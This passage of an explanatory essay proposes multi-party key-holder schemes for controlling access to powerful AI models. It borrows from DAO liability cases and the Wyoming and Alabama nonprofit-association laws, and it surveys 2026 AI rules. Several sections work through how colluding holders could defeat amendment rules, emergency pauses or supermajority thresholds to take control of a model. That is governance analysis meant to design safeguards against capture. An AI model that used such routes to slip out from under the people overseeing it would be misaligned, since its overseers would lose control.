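Investors have sued DAO members too. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four venture capital firms. One party argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). The court nevertheless let the investor's suit proceed on the theory that Lido was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for the whole debt. It dismissed the claim against one firm, Robot Ventures, because he had accused it only of buying tokens, JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle”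 Chronicles* reports. The ruling, issued on 18 November 2024, decided motions to dismiss, so it did not settle who was liable, as Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains.

This reasoning discourages members from voting, because voting may expose them to liability that merely holding tokens may not. Turnout in these organisations is already low. Voting against a harmful release may not protect a member much, because partners generally share a partnership's debts however they voted.

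Some US states now offer DAOs legal protection. Wyoming's law, in force since July 2024, treats a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association" as separate from its members for contract and tort claims, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21* (2026) includes smart contracts among such an association's governing principles. A similar Alabama law, expected to take full effect on 1 October 2026, requires at least 100 members and forbids paying profits to them, according to The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities*.

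A committee of five key holders would be too small to qualify under Alabama's law. A larger association could appoint the five as its administrators, but West Virginia's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* defines administrators as people who carry out tasks at the members' direction, whereas key holders are useful because they can refuse. Protecting members from personal liability also leaves less money for victims. If an association with $20 million approves a use that causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay at most 2% of the loss.

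Holders can also cause harm by wrongly withholding approval. Suppose a power company under attack needs a restricted model to repair its software, and three of the five holders don't answer. Courts are generally more reluctant to punish a failure to help than a harmful act, unless the person had a duty to help. The terms of appointment would have to create that duty, for example by requiring each holder to reply within six hours and give reasons.

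Appointed bodies are easier to hold accountable because regulators and company directors have legal duties and can be removed through established procedures. People harmed by a decision know whom to sue or which court can review it. Traceable anonymous signatures could still hide from the public which members had signed. The main weakness is the power to appoint and dismiss, because a president who can fire a regulator at will effectively controls that regulator's key. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that only an independent tribunal can dismiss a key holder, and only for misconduct.

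### Replacing key holders and acting in emergencies

Key holders die, software has errors, and circumstances change, so every mechanism needs a way to amend it. But whoever can amend it may also be able to defeat it. Before the transfer to the DAO, bZeroX had administrator keys that let it update the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. Someone with equivalent keys to an AI system could change or suspend it without winning a vote.

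The amendment rule must be at least as strict as the rule it can change. Suppose five of seven key holders must approve any use of a model, but four can replace a holder. Four plotters can expel an opponent, appoint an ally and reach five, so the real threshold is four. Limiting replacements to one a year would slow them down. But if one official filled every vacancy, that official could choose five of the seven within five years. Dividing the appointments among several institutions gives better protection than staggering them.

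Four other safeguards are common in constitutions, companies or DAOs, and each can also help a small group.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How a small group could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period | A takeover that opponents discover too late | Continue the misuse while a correction waits |
| Supermajority | Changes by a narrow faction | Block the repair of a rule that benefits it |
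| Expiry date | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Refuse to renew a useful rule until it gets concessions |
| Outside court | Changes that break the mechanism's own rules | Put pressure on the judges or ignore the ruling |

A waiting period is probably the best safeguard when replacing key holders, since this is rarely too urgent to wait a month. During that month, opponents could go to court or warn the public. Requiring a supermajority suits changes to the basic rules, but not fixing a dangerous software flaw, because if six of seven holders must agree, any two can block the fix.

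In an emergency, a few holders should be able to stop a model but not unlock it. The power to stop it also needs limits. Suppose any two of seven holders can pause a model for 14 days, and each pair may do so once every 90 days. Four hostile holders can form six different pairs, enough to keep the model off for 84 of the 90 days. If each holder may join only one pause in that time, the same four can pause the model only twice, for a total of 28 days. More holders should have to agree to a longer pause.

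A court could also hold a key. Its signature might be required to replace a holder or extend an emergency, but not for ordinary use. The judges would not have to understand every request, and could not run the model themselves. If the holders lived in several countries, a single national court would again give one government a special role, so two of three courts in different countries might have to sign. Getting those signatures would be slow, and no written procedure can cover every case. The people who run the machines may still override the rules in a crisis, as Ethereum's users did after the theft from The DAO.

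### What do the laws and accords of 2026 require?

The main AI rules of 2026 cover testing, reporting and internal management. None of those described here requires a developer to give outsiders technical control over a model.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but that person would be a weak check on misuse by the president who appointed them.

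State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, but lets them choose the method. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026.

After the June order, Anthropic promised to work with the government and other companies towards a shared standard for security and evaluation, which would also be voluntary. It wants binding regulation to follow, with the same rules for all leading developers.

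An auditor can report that a chief executive has used an unrestricted model, and a board committee can object, but neither can block its use by withholding a key. Legislators could give a key share to a separate body, so that nobody could run such a model without that body's consent. The auditor should not hold the share, because it would then be reviewing uses it had approved.
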